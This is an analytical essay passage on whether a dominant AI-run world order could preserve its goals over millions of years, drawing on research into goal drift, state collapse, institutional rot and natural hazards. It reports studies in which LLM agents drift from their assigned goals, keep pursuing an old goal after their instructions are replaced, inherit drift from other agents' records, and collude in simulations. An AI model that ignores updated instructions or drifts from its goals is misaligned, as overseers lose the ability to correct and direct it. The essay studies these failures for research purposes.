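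Suppose the agent reasons from a set of axioms T, and acts only if it can prove from T that the action is safe. It wants a successor that also reasons from T but will face situations the agent can't foresee. The agent can't check the successor's future decisions one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that every statement provable from T is true.

The guarantee "if T proves S, then S is true" must also hold when S is "0 = 1". Since "0 = 1" is false, the guarantee implies that T never proves it, and therefore that T is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem further implies that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. T therefore cannot guarantee its conclusions before proving them, a limit known as the *Löbian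 obstacle*.

The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms, which its own axioms can prove sound. But that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own. If each handover used up one of a hundred levels of strength, the line of successors would end after a hundred handovers.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, each an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow this kind of self-reference, and offers two logics that avoid the obstacle.

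Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it thinks for longer. If it knows that its future self will assign certain probabilities to a sequence of claims, it starts to assign them itself in a timely way. This is an advance on the problem of trusting one's future beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether to trust a successor's goals, because a successor could have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue something else.

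*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem as harder when the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) says that a system may become harder to understand faster than it gets better at understanding, and so lose the ability to analyse itself. The same paper describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which a system never makes a change because making it later always looks just as good.

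It is also unclear how much of this applies to real AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent's proofs about its surroundings would have to assume prior probabilities, so they would be no more reliable than statistical calculations. That objection looks stronger now, since the leading systems are neural networks that learn from data.

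The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't show that goals will drift. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and they still make plans and keep to them. But such a proof would have been most valuable to a system that had to make thousands of handovers, because ordinary testing can't show that each one is safe enough. Theoretical work since 2013 hasn't supplied a practical alternative.

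### Goal drift in present AI agents

Researchers can now measure whether AI agents keep to a goal, at least over short periods. These agents are language models that take actions through software tools. They usually receive their goal as written instructions that remain in their input throughout the task, so any drift happens without a change to the written goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model's instructions were to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while news articles and emails from colleagues pressed it to care about profits. In another, they swapped the two goals. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would give a score of 0.2.

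When the goal was stated simply, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to make profits. The drift was greatly reduced when a more forceful instruction told the model to ignore everything else.

In a harder test, the models were told to make profits first, as a temporary step, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, each representing a financial quarter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better, keeping almost perfectly to the goal even after 64 steps of profit-making, a record of more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In 240 runs, it never drifted in what it bought. Overall, the models drifted more often through inaction, by failing to sell the polluting stocks they already held.

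To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they instead filled the record with examples of nonsensical replies from the model, drift rose with the number of examples. They conclude that models tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

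Newer models do much better on the basic test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which was also in the earlier test, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and a written record from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, many of them drifted too. In the hardest version, with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the unsuitable stocks.

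This result matters more for a dominant AI system than the basic scores do. An institution could restart its judges from a clean file and still brief them with a long record of past decisions. If those decisions had drifted, a fresh judge might treat them as precedent and continue the drift. Voting wouldn't help much if all the judges read the same record.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the instructions partway through with ones that set the opposite goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This is a failure for a company that wants an obedient agent, but a founder who wanted the goal to be permanent might welcome it. The same tendency to continue past behaviour can make a system keep its goal or drift from it, depending on what the past behaviour was.

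The models' own trained values also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave programming agents tasks with a rule to follow and found that they drifted much more in some directions than in others. It identifies three likely factors: how well the goal fits the model's values, the pressure on the agent, and the amount of accumulated context. The effect of a written goal therefore depends on values spread across the rest of the system, which shape how the model interprets it.

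"Drift" probably covers several failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates cases where the agent is no longer considering the goal from cases where it still is but has lost track of which object the goal concerns. A better archive could help with the first. The second is closer to an ontological crisis, although it comes from weak attention rather than a discovery about the world.

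Drift is also hard to catch as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no agreed way to tell drift from proper adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives.

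### Agents that change themselves

In the stock-trading tests, the models stayed fixed and only their input text grew. A system that ran for millennia would probably also rewrite its memory, its tools or its own parameters. Researchers have begun to study agents that do this, called *self-evolving agents*.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes four ways in which agents become less safe: changes to the model's parameters, the build-up of memories, corrupted tools and worsening workflows. For example, a model that trains on its own output may refuse fewer dangerous requests, and stored experiences may contain unsafe habits that override the agent's original constraints. Agents can become less safe in these ways without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) tests for this kind of misalignment, which can arise when an agent adapts to succeed at its immediate task or to please its users.

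*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that part of the reason is shallow safety training, which is often added late and easily worn away by later changes. If so, deeper training might solve much of the problem. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that even a perfectly aligned agent might not stay aligned, because adaptation itself can produce sudden and lasting misalignment. In one of its simulations, several initially cautious agents saw others succeed by colluding in the first round. By the third round, every agent was colluding, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the drift.

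These experiments provide little evidence about what would happen over thousands of years. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) mentions a recent test in which agents learn from a single environment for 12 to 72 hours. A million years contains about 120 million periods of 72 hours, and a perfect record in a few hundred tests couldn't rule out frequent drift on that scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 clean runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its true failure rate is below about 1.2 per cent per run. If each run had lasted three days, that would still allow more than one failure a year.

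Researchers also can't assume that drift builds up at a steady rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovers. These meltdowns are not clearly connected to the model's working memory filling up. If failures are rare and sudden, a smooth curve extrapolated from short tests would miss them.

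The experiments don't support confident pessimism either. They test individual models without the supervision, restarts and specialised judges that a rich institution could afford, and the improvement between the 2025 and 2026 results suggests that some of this drift is an ordinary engineering fault. They do show that an intact written goal doesn't guarantee faithful behaviour. It is still unknown whether a mature technology could provide whatever else is needed.

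### Avoiding drift by refusing to learn

An institution that couldn't make learning safe could limit it instead, and Finnveden and colleagues describe increasingly drastic ways to do so. If some argument regularly made its AI systems disagree or doubt their founching principles, the institution could stop them from considering it, and settle any related decision by choosing an option that was imperfect but clearly not disastrous. It could build simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. It could stop all philosophy that might change its values, or stop technological and social change altogether. Even an incoherent set of values could last in this way if the institution kept anyone from noticing the incoherence.

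A filter can block an argument that has already caused trouble, but somebody has to encounter each new argument first. The institution could give that job to an isolated copy of the AI and erase the copy afterwards, but the institution would still need to judge from the outside whether the copy had gone wrong or discovered something important.

The filter might also block a warning. Suppose a regime exists to preserve a religion that teaches that the Sun will never change. It would treat evidence that the Sun is growing hotter as an attack on its founding principles, and the measures that protected its goal would also stop it from leaving the Earth in time.

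Finnveden and colleagues think that purely technological progress is unlikely to cause value drift, so the institution might compromise by continuing with engineering and giving up philosophy. This would probably work for technologies such as better batteries. It is less convincing for basic science, since de Blanc's example of a crisis comes from physics, and research on minds could change what a system means by "person" as much as any philosophical argument could.

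The better compromise may be to do research for a time and then stop. Suppose, for illustration, that open research carries a 1 in 10 million chance per year of changing the institution's goals. Over a million years the total risk would be about 10 per cent, and over a billion years a change would be almost certain. An institution that stopped all research on its first day would avoid that risk, but without space travel it would end with the Earth. If it did research for 10,000 years, learned to live in space and then stopped, the risk from research would be about 0.1 per cent.

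The institution would have difficulty knowing when to stop learning. It could continue until it had an answer to every known danger, but there might be others it hadn't discovered. It would also have to keep enough understanding to operate its old technology in new conditions. Stagnation is therefore a fairly convincing route to stability for millions of years on a familiar planet. Over billions of years it looks much riskier, because the institution would be relying on having already learned everything it needed to know.

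### Would reflection lead every goal to the same place?

If moral convergence is true, a dominant AI system that began by enforcing one religion and another that began by maximising human pleasure would end up behaving alike, provided both continued to reflect. The founders' choice of goal would have only a temporary effect.

Finnveden and colleagues consider this possible and mention two ways it might happen. One is *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Sufficiently thoughtful minds might all discover these facts. The other is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar reasoners elsewhere in a vast universe will choose, which may give them all a reason to act on a compromise between their values. Such cooperation could change a system's behaviour without changing its ultimate goal,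 because compromise would be the best way to pursue that goal.

Moral realism alone wouldn't be enough to produce convergence. A system might correctly conclude that its treatment of its subjects was wrong and carry on, because its goal was to enforce a constitution rather than to do what is right. The discovery would change its conduct only if it already wanted to follow moral truth, or if it had a kind of mind in which recognising a moral truth creates the motivation to act on it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgement alone motivates people, and it seems especially doubtful that it would motivate an AI designed around a separate utility function. The discovery would be more likely to change the conduct of a system with distributed, humanlike values.

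The main reply is that a system could decline to reflect on its goals, although Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would. The reply succeeds as a point about feasibility, but it uncomfortably implies that the orders most likely to keep peculiar or cruel goals would be those that had made sure never to examine them.

Some founders might not want that protection. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost no one would build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. A group that was unsure of its values might instead tell the system to protect a long process of deliberation and follow its recommendations. If that process led the system to give up the group's original religion, the system would still be pursuing its stored goal, and its founders would have endorsed the change in advance. By the definitions used here, this would be neither value drift nor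 a disruption, even if the society it governed became unrecognisable.

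## Do the failures of past states and organisations predict its decay?

No government or company has kept the same goals for ten thousand years, and most states have ended within a few centuries. Anyone who expects an AI-run order to last for millions of years has to explain why it would not end for the same reasons. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI could remove the main causes of past instability. The economist Robin Hanson thinks complex systems also decay because they lose flexibility as they adapt, and he worries that a world without rivals would have nothing to replace them with. The record of dictators and empires is fairly weak evidence against a lasting AI-run order, but Hanson's worry is harder to answer.

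### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why governments have failed to last, without claiming that the list is complete.

Foreign powers have invaded many states, but outsiders can also destabilise a state just by existing. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outside rivals. This stability would come from political unification rather than from AI itself, since an AI administration that ruled half the planet would still have a rival in the other half. World government has been technically feasible for only a short time, so Finnveden and colleagues think its absence so far is little evidence about the future.

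New technologies can favour new values. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. At technological maturity, no major inventions would be left to have this effect. Finnveden and colleagues think the effect could end sooner. If one coalition already dominates and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, a previously powerless group is unlikely to overtake it just because an invention suits that group's values. They also expect values to restrict the behaviour of AI systems much less than that of people. For example, an AI administration devoted to equality could still organise its farm machines in a strict hierarchy if that produced more wheat.

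Many governments have also fallen to rebellion. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the protesters they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. If AI systems aligned with the regime did the work of soldiers and officials, nobody in a position to betray the regime would want to. Rebels would then have to defeat the regime's forces without help from defectors, which Finnveden and colleagues consider implausible if the regime is far more powerful than its subjects.

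The remaining cause is ageing and death. Every human ruler eventually hands over power to someone who may want something else, and in democracies each generation brings new views. AI systems wouldn't age, and storing copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

### Succession and the ageless dictator

Bryan Caplan, an economist who has written about totalitarianism, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving toward a market economy. In another Econlib post, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty believers who take risks, so a country's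 prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. He thinks China was very lucky to get Deng instead of a second Mao.

A totalitarian state could try to train its future leaders more carefully, but Caplan thinks rival states make this difficult. If the state shuts out foreign influences, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets them in, its future leaders can see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and they may lose faith in the system. A world government wouldn't face this dilemma. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is movement toward world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem. On Econlib (2008), he put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years at 5 per cent. A dominant AI system could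 avoid both the problem of rivals and the problem of succession, since it would have no equals and wouldn't need an heir.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, doubts that ageing matters so much. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, contrast his view with Caplan's estimate that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. Sandberg modelled how age affects political leaders' chance of losing power, using data on past leaders, and found that without ageing, dictators would rule for about four years longer than their actual average of 12 years or more. The risk of losing power is high at first, falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors, and slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, because the people around them usually remove them first.

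Sandberg's average could hide the cases that matter most. If ageing made no difference to 98 dictators out of 100 but shortened the rule of the other two by 200 years each, the average loss would also be four years. Such cases would be very hard to detect in data on mortal rulers. Ageing may also limit dictators' rule more than it used to. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

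If Sandberg is right, an AI ruler's immortality would add fairly little to the stability of its regime. The loyalty of the systems around it would matter much more, so this part of the case depends mainly on solving the alignment problem.

### How a state's risk of ending changes with age

States usually outlive their rulers, so their lifespans give a longer record. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, a method normally used to study human deaths or mechanical failures, to premodern states. The data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, a pattern the university says was similar all over the world. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every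 six or seven years, which is why few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few of them lasted for millennia.

Scheffer and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of resilience. Conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts ended these states, but a young state might have survived a drought that ended an old one. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) reproduces their conceptual model, in which even a moderate shock can push an ageing society into a self-sustaining change.

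These results give some support to the idea that states decay, since bad luck alone wouldn't make older states more fragile. The levelling off suggests that the decay eventually stops, but the average risk could also level off while each surviving state keeps getting weaker. This can happen if some states are sturdier than others, because the fragile ones end early and leave the sturdier ones behind.

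A flat risk can still be high. Suppose an old state has a 1 in 200 chance of ending each year. It then has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk about 7,000 times lower. The study can't show whether an AI system could achieve that, because the states in it had human rulers and nearly all had neighbours.

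### Hanson's argument that adaptive systems rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson divides systems into those that decay with age and those that keep renewing themselves. His examples of decay, which he calls rot, include:

- Organisms, which age and die after an initial period of growth.
- Firms, which grow more slowly as they get older, although their risk of closing doesn't seem to depend on age.
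- Empires, which have consistently risen and then fallen.
- Legal systems, which become more complex and harder to change.
- Large software systems, which owners almost always end up discarding and rewriting from scratch.

Hanson gives biospheres and competitive industries as examples of renewal. Life on Earth has accumulated innovations and spread into new environments even though every organism dies. An industry with many firms can keep improving while individual firms stagnate, because new firms take the stagnant firms' customers. Hanson cites evidence that innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry.

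Hanson explains the difference by separating wear from a problem that adaptation creates. A chair decays because its materials do, and an owner willing to pay can keep a car or a building in nearly original condition by replacing worn parts. In another Overcoming Bias post, he argues that replacing parts doesn't work for complex adaptive systems such as firms, because they adapt by changing how their parts relate to one another.

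For example, the programmers of a payment program first write separate modules for prices and taxes. When a new tax law requires a quick change, they make the tax module depend on details of the price module. Then a new type of customer needs an exception in both. After hundreds of such changes, altering one part is likely to break several others. Each change takes more work than the last, so the owners make fewer changes, and the program gradually falls behind its users' needs. Replacing parts wouldn't help, because no single part has failed.

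Programmers can "refactor" a program, or simplify its structure, much as the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised. Hanson thinks this usually helps only temporarily, and that designers who report stopping rot completely mostly work on systems that are small and simple, face stable conditions, or receive "crazy amounts of redesign effort".

Hanson allows one clear exception among complex systems, which is that some generalist species must have stayed flexible over eons. If every species had lost adaptability as it evolved, life would have become steadily worse at coping with change and would eventually have died out. His best guess is that a species can't stay flexible without a substantial sacrifice. Species that avoided it may have won for a while, but they eventually died out and left the Earth to those that had made it.

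A world government might resemble a single firm more than an industry, and if it became rigid, no competitor could replace it. Hanson presents this as a risk to investigate and asks whether keeping the government simple and modular would be enough to prevent it. He is more openly sceptical that an eternal AI mind would preserve its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also on Overcoming Bias, he replies that cities, nations and software are roughly immortal too, but their values often change.

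Among Hanson's examples, older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to close, so slowing down doesn't mean that a firm is close to failing. Outdated software and inefficient firms tend to disappear because someone offers a better alternative. But a dominant AI system could become clumsy and wasteful and still remain in power, because nobody would be able to replace it. The danger would come from problems that don't depend on rivals, such as an unfamiliar crop disease or a power grid fault. If the system had become too rigid, it might fail to deal with one it could once have handled easily.

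### Can one system stay united without an enemy?

In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy gives a different reason to expect trouble in a world without rivals. He argues that minds and governments are only ever partly unified, and only while they pursue narrow goals against outside resistance. When that resistance disappears, they return to internal conflict, which on his view would destroy any agent that took over the world.

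One source of division is specialisation. A government needs armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and Tivy claims that their practical incentives conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. Another is uncertainty about which plan will work. A superintelligent system might be unable to tell whether to base its economy on conventional industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. It would have to build both, and they would compete for space and resources. With no outside enemy, each faction would try to gain independence from the others, and wars between them would destroy anything of value that didn't help a faction win. Tivy doesn't think a superintelligent dictator could prevent this. Its subordinates would learn to evade it, or it would absorb so much of their conflict that its own mind lost coherence.

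Tivy is right that no known mind or government is fully unified. But human officials compete partly for careers and status, which AI systems needn't want. If two AI departments had exactly the same goal, each would give up resources whenever it believed the other could use them better. They might disagree about which could use them better, but evidence or a central judge could settle many such disputes. Tivy therefore needs to explain why departments would come to value their own survival. Training could cause this, since an institution that rewarded departments for their results might gradually select systems that protect their own budgets. Tivy also cites the theorems of Gödel and Löb, but these don't imply that a system's parts will fight.

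Finnveden et al. and Caplan expect the loss of outside rivals to make a regime more stable, while Hanson and Tivy expect it to cause decay. Japan offers a small test, because it had little contact with foreign powers from the late 1630s to 1853. The country did not break up without a serious outside threat, and it was mostly at peace internally. Its weapons fell far behind those of other countries, but this became dangerous only when outsiders arrived. This example counts against the strongest version of Tivy's claim, although two centuries is very short compared with a million years.

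### A single goal in an unpredictable world

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that even a fully unified system might adapt badly if it had only one fixed goal. He is mainly replying to the fear that an AI might exterminate humanity to pursue a goal such as making paperclips, but his argument also bears on whether a dominant AI system could cope with a changing world.

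Heylighen points out that animals don't give every action a single overall score. They have many partly independent drives, which often conflict. An animal approaching food may ignore its fear until it hears a twig crack, then fear takes over and it runs. Heylighen considers such inconsistency useful because competing drives prevent extreme behaviour and let the animal change strategy quickly.

An agent with a single goal would have to judge everything by its effect on that goal. Heylighen thinks this is impossible in the real world, because the number of possible sequences of events grows exponentially with their length. Even a game of chess with 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to its goal would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, software bugs and much else. It would also have to consider how its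 remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but the metal can rust.

Chess is also a good counterexample. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and the best of them beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Heylighen accepts that more computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, but replies that societies, markets and the weather are much less predictable. They are, but this shows only that an agent needs many rules of thumb to deal with them. It could still use all of those rules to serve one goal.

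The objection is strongest against an AI system built to maximise one simple quantity, which could respond badly to anything its designers had overlooked. A system whose stored goal was a mind with many humanlike values would have more of the variety that Heylighen recommends. That variety may help it adapt, but such values are also harder to protect from drift.

### Restoration, fresh starts and internal competition

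Unlike past empires, an AI institution could regularly restore its AI systems from their original files, which would undo wear and remove any entanglement that had built up inside them. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalls a similar idea about a society of emulated human minds. He had guessed that each emulation would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that copies of fresh scans of young people would have to replace it.

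Restoring an AI system from its original files would not by itself solve failure to adapt, because those files contain nothing about what has changed since. The restored system would have to learn about the present world, something like the way human babies do. Babies today are biologically much like those born ten thousand years ago, but they can grow up to fly aircraft. An AI system that learned as well as they do could catch up too, although this learning might change its goals. Restoring the AI systems would also leave the laws, factories and computer networks around them as entangled as before.

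In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one reader objected to Hanson that laws rot but the legitimate authority behind them doesn't. The British Parliament, for example, could scrap every law and pass a minimal replacement without losing its legitimacy. An AI institution could similarly keep its goal and redesign everything else from time to time. This would address failure to adapt as well as wear, because designers could fit each new version to current conditions. Hanson's main claim is that people don't know how to prevent rot without using an unreasonable amount of resources, but a system without competitors could use that much.

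Each redesign could also introduce a fatal mistake or a slightly different goal. Life has continued through many extinctions because other species survived when one became too rigid to adapt. A dominant AI system would have no such backup unless it created one, for example by trying each new design in one region while the old design ran the rest of the world.

The institution could go further and have many units compete permanently, each trying its own methods, and replace the units that do badly. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias knew of no complex integrated system that had thrived for long without competition, which gives an organisation feedback on how well it is solving its problems. Semi-independent units can also fail without bringing down the rest. Internal competition is the most direct remedy for failure to adapt, because nobody has to know in advance which method will work.

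This remedy is also the most likely to create the factions Tivy describes. The institution would also need some measure of success, and Heylighen warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is a target. If the goal were to preserve democracy and the measure were voter turnout, the winning units might be those that forced people to vote.

To limit these risks, the institution could confine the competition to designs and methods, and let judges restored from the original files choose the winners. Competition could then improve every part of the system except the judges. The genetic code is a partly encouraging comparison, since it has barely changed in billions of years while the organisms that use it have changed enormously. But the genetic code is compatible with almost any organism, whereas a fixed goal has to rule out most of the ways a civilisation could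 change.

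## Which natural events could end it?

An asteroid impact could destroy a dominant AI system even if the system had kept its goals intact and stayed adaptable. The chance of this depends on whether the system would be vulnerable to the same things as humans. Machines need electricity, cooling and spare parts rather than the sunlight, crops and breathable air that people need.

### The natural risk to humanity

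Ord estimates the natural risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stays constant, the chance of surviving natural risks for a million years is 37 per cent, and for ten million years it is about 1 in 22,000.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Tripling the risk would cut the million-year figure to about 5 per cent, and dividing it by three would raise the figure to about 72 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even this range is wide enough, since the order of magnitude may still be in doubt after years of research.

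*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fossil record to estimate how high the rate of extinction from natural causes could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had only a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which makes a rate above 1 in 870,000 per year unlikely. The method also covers unidentified dangers, provided they haven't grown over time.

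This evidence might be misleading, because nobody would be around to study the record if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that the resulting bias is probably small. If extinction were very common, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, so humanity's long history suggests that extinction is not that common.

Most of Ord's total comes from supervolcanoes, whose risk he puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this as 100 times the risk from asteroids and comets combined. The figure is high partly because scientists understand eruptions much less well than asteroids. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could kill everyone, so 37 per cent may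 be too pessimistic even for people.

If machines could survive every supervolcano and faced only the asteroid risk of about one in a million per century, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years. The case for a long-lived AI civilisation therefore depends mostly on whether it could do without sunlight.

### Hazards that preparation could remove

Large eruptions and impacts threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight, so plants die and animals starve. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation could easily survive this with nuclear power, or with enough stored energy to last several years. Biological pandemics wouldn't affect it directly. A software fault that copies itself might arise by accident, but error correction would suppress most random changes of the kind that let biological diseases evolve.

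The intervals below come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and from ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. The dangers to machines are inferred from how each event causes damage.

| Event | Average interval | Main danger to people | Main danger to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | Crop failure | Ash, loss of solar power |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | Crop failure, if it raises enough dust | Destruction near the impact |
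| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | Worldwide crop failure | Wider destruction, loss of solar power |
| Flood basalt (a series of vast lava flows) | 20 to 32 million years | Lasting changes to the air and oceans | Loss of sites under the lava |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | 100 to 500 million years | Loss of the ozone layer | Radiation damage to exposed electronics |

Planning can greatly reduce the risk from asteroids. The average interval in the table implies a risk of about 1 in 5,000 per century of an impact by an asteroid at least 1 km across. For the coming century, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of these objects. That lower estimate covers only the coming century, so the system would have to keep searching and be able to deflect whatever it found. Without deflection, it should expect about two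 such impacts in a million years.

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km across, and it did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. A much larger object could melt the Earth's surface and destroy every site on it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such objects are far rarer and expect future technology to be very effective at detecting and deflecting them.

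Flood basalt eruptions can last for hundreds of thousands of years. If they dimmed the sunlight for long, the system would need a permanent source of power, not just a few years of stored energy. But lava flows that develop this slowly would leave plenty of time to move equipment.

Unlike most natural hazards, solar storms are worse for machines than for people. The Sun sometimes throws out clouds of charged particles, which disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines. In 1989 one of these storms blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, and a stronger one in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. Tree rings contain traces of much more intense bursts of particles, probably from the Sun, that happened very roughly once every thousand years. Early humans would hardly have noticed them, so humanity's long survival is no evidence that a civilisation of machines could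 withstand them.

A system that lasted a million years would go through about a thousand of these extreme bursts, any one of which could damage equipment on several continents. The defences are fairly ordinary: shielding, spare transformers, a quick way to disconnect long power lines, and some essential copies kept underground and switched off. The system would also have many chances to learn from its mistakes, which it wouldn't have with a disaster that comes once in a hundred million years.

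Exploding stars are an even smaller threat. Ord estimates the chance that one will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years at one in a billion. Machines don't need an ozone layer, and a few metres of rock would protect them from most of the radiation.

### Power, industry and repair

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an AI civilisation would last for at least millions of years, because global disasters are rare and machines do not depend on sunlight. They assume that it would store, at many sites, whatever it needed to rebuild. Data is easy to store this way, but industrial capacity is much harder. A nuclear reactor needs fuel, pumps and control chips, and a chip factory needs pure chemicals and precise machines from other factories.

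Suppose the system's computers last 20 years and it keeps enough spares for another five. A disaster then destroys the only region that makes chips, and rebuilding takes 30 years. Even if the disaster damages none of the system's computers, the last of them will fail before the new factories open. More copies of the AI's files wouldn't help. The system would need a complete production chain on each continent, or enough spares to cover the longest plausible rebuilding period.

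Disasters can also overlap. If the system needed 30 years to recover from each large eruption, an extreme solar storm would have about a 3 per cent chance of striking during any one recovery. At the higher estimated rate of one eruption every 17,000 years, about 59 would occur in a million years, and the chance of an extreme storm striking during at least one recovery would be over 80 per cent. A plan that dealt with each hazard separately would therefore probably fail at some point during that time.

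Seth Baum, a risk researcher cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, similarly objects that humanity's survival record doesn't capture how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention one such interaction, in which a country mistakes a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates. A dominant AI system would have no equal to retaliate against, but its automated defences could also mistake a natural event for an attack.

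None of these problems looks unsolvable for a system that controls most of the world's industry. But independence from sunlight isn't enough to keep the rate low. The system must also keep spare industrial capacity that it might not need for a hundred thousand years, even while arrangements that use fewer resources appear to work just as well.

### The brightening Sun

The Sun grows brighter as it ages, which will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Ord expects the planet to remain habitable for complex life for roughly another 500 million to 1 billion years. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that all eukaryotic life, including every plant and animal, will die out in 1 to 2 billion years. They estimate that the Sun will expand and consume the Earth in 7 to 8 billion years.

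Machines could outlast plants and animals on a hotter planet, since they don't need food or mild weather. They could also block some of the sunlight. Ord thinks shading could keep the Earth habitable for as long as the Sun survives, and that the technology is almost within reach. He guessed that the shade would have to block an extra 1 per cent of sunlight every billion years, but the Sun brightens by roughly 10 per cent in that time, so the shade would have to block about ten times as much as he suggested. This still looks feasible for a civilisation with hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Shade wouldn't help once the Sun expanded enough to engulf the planet.

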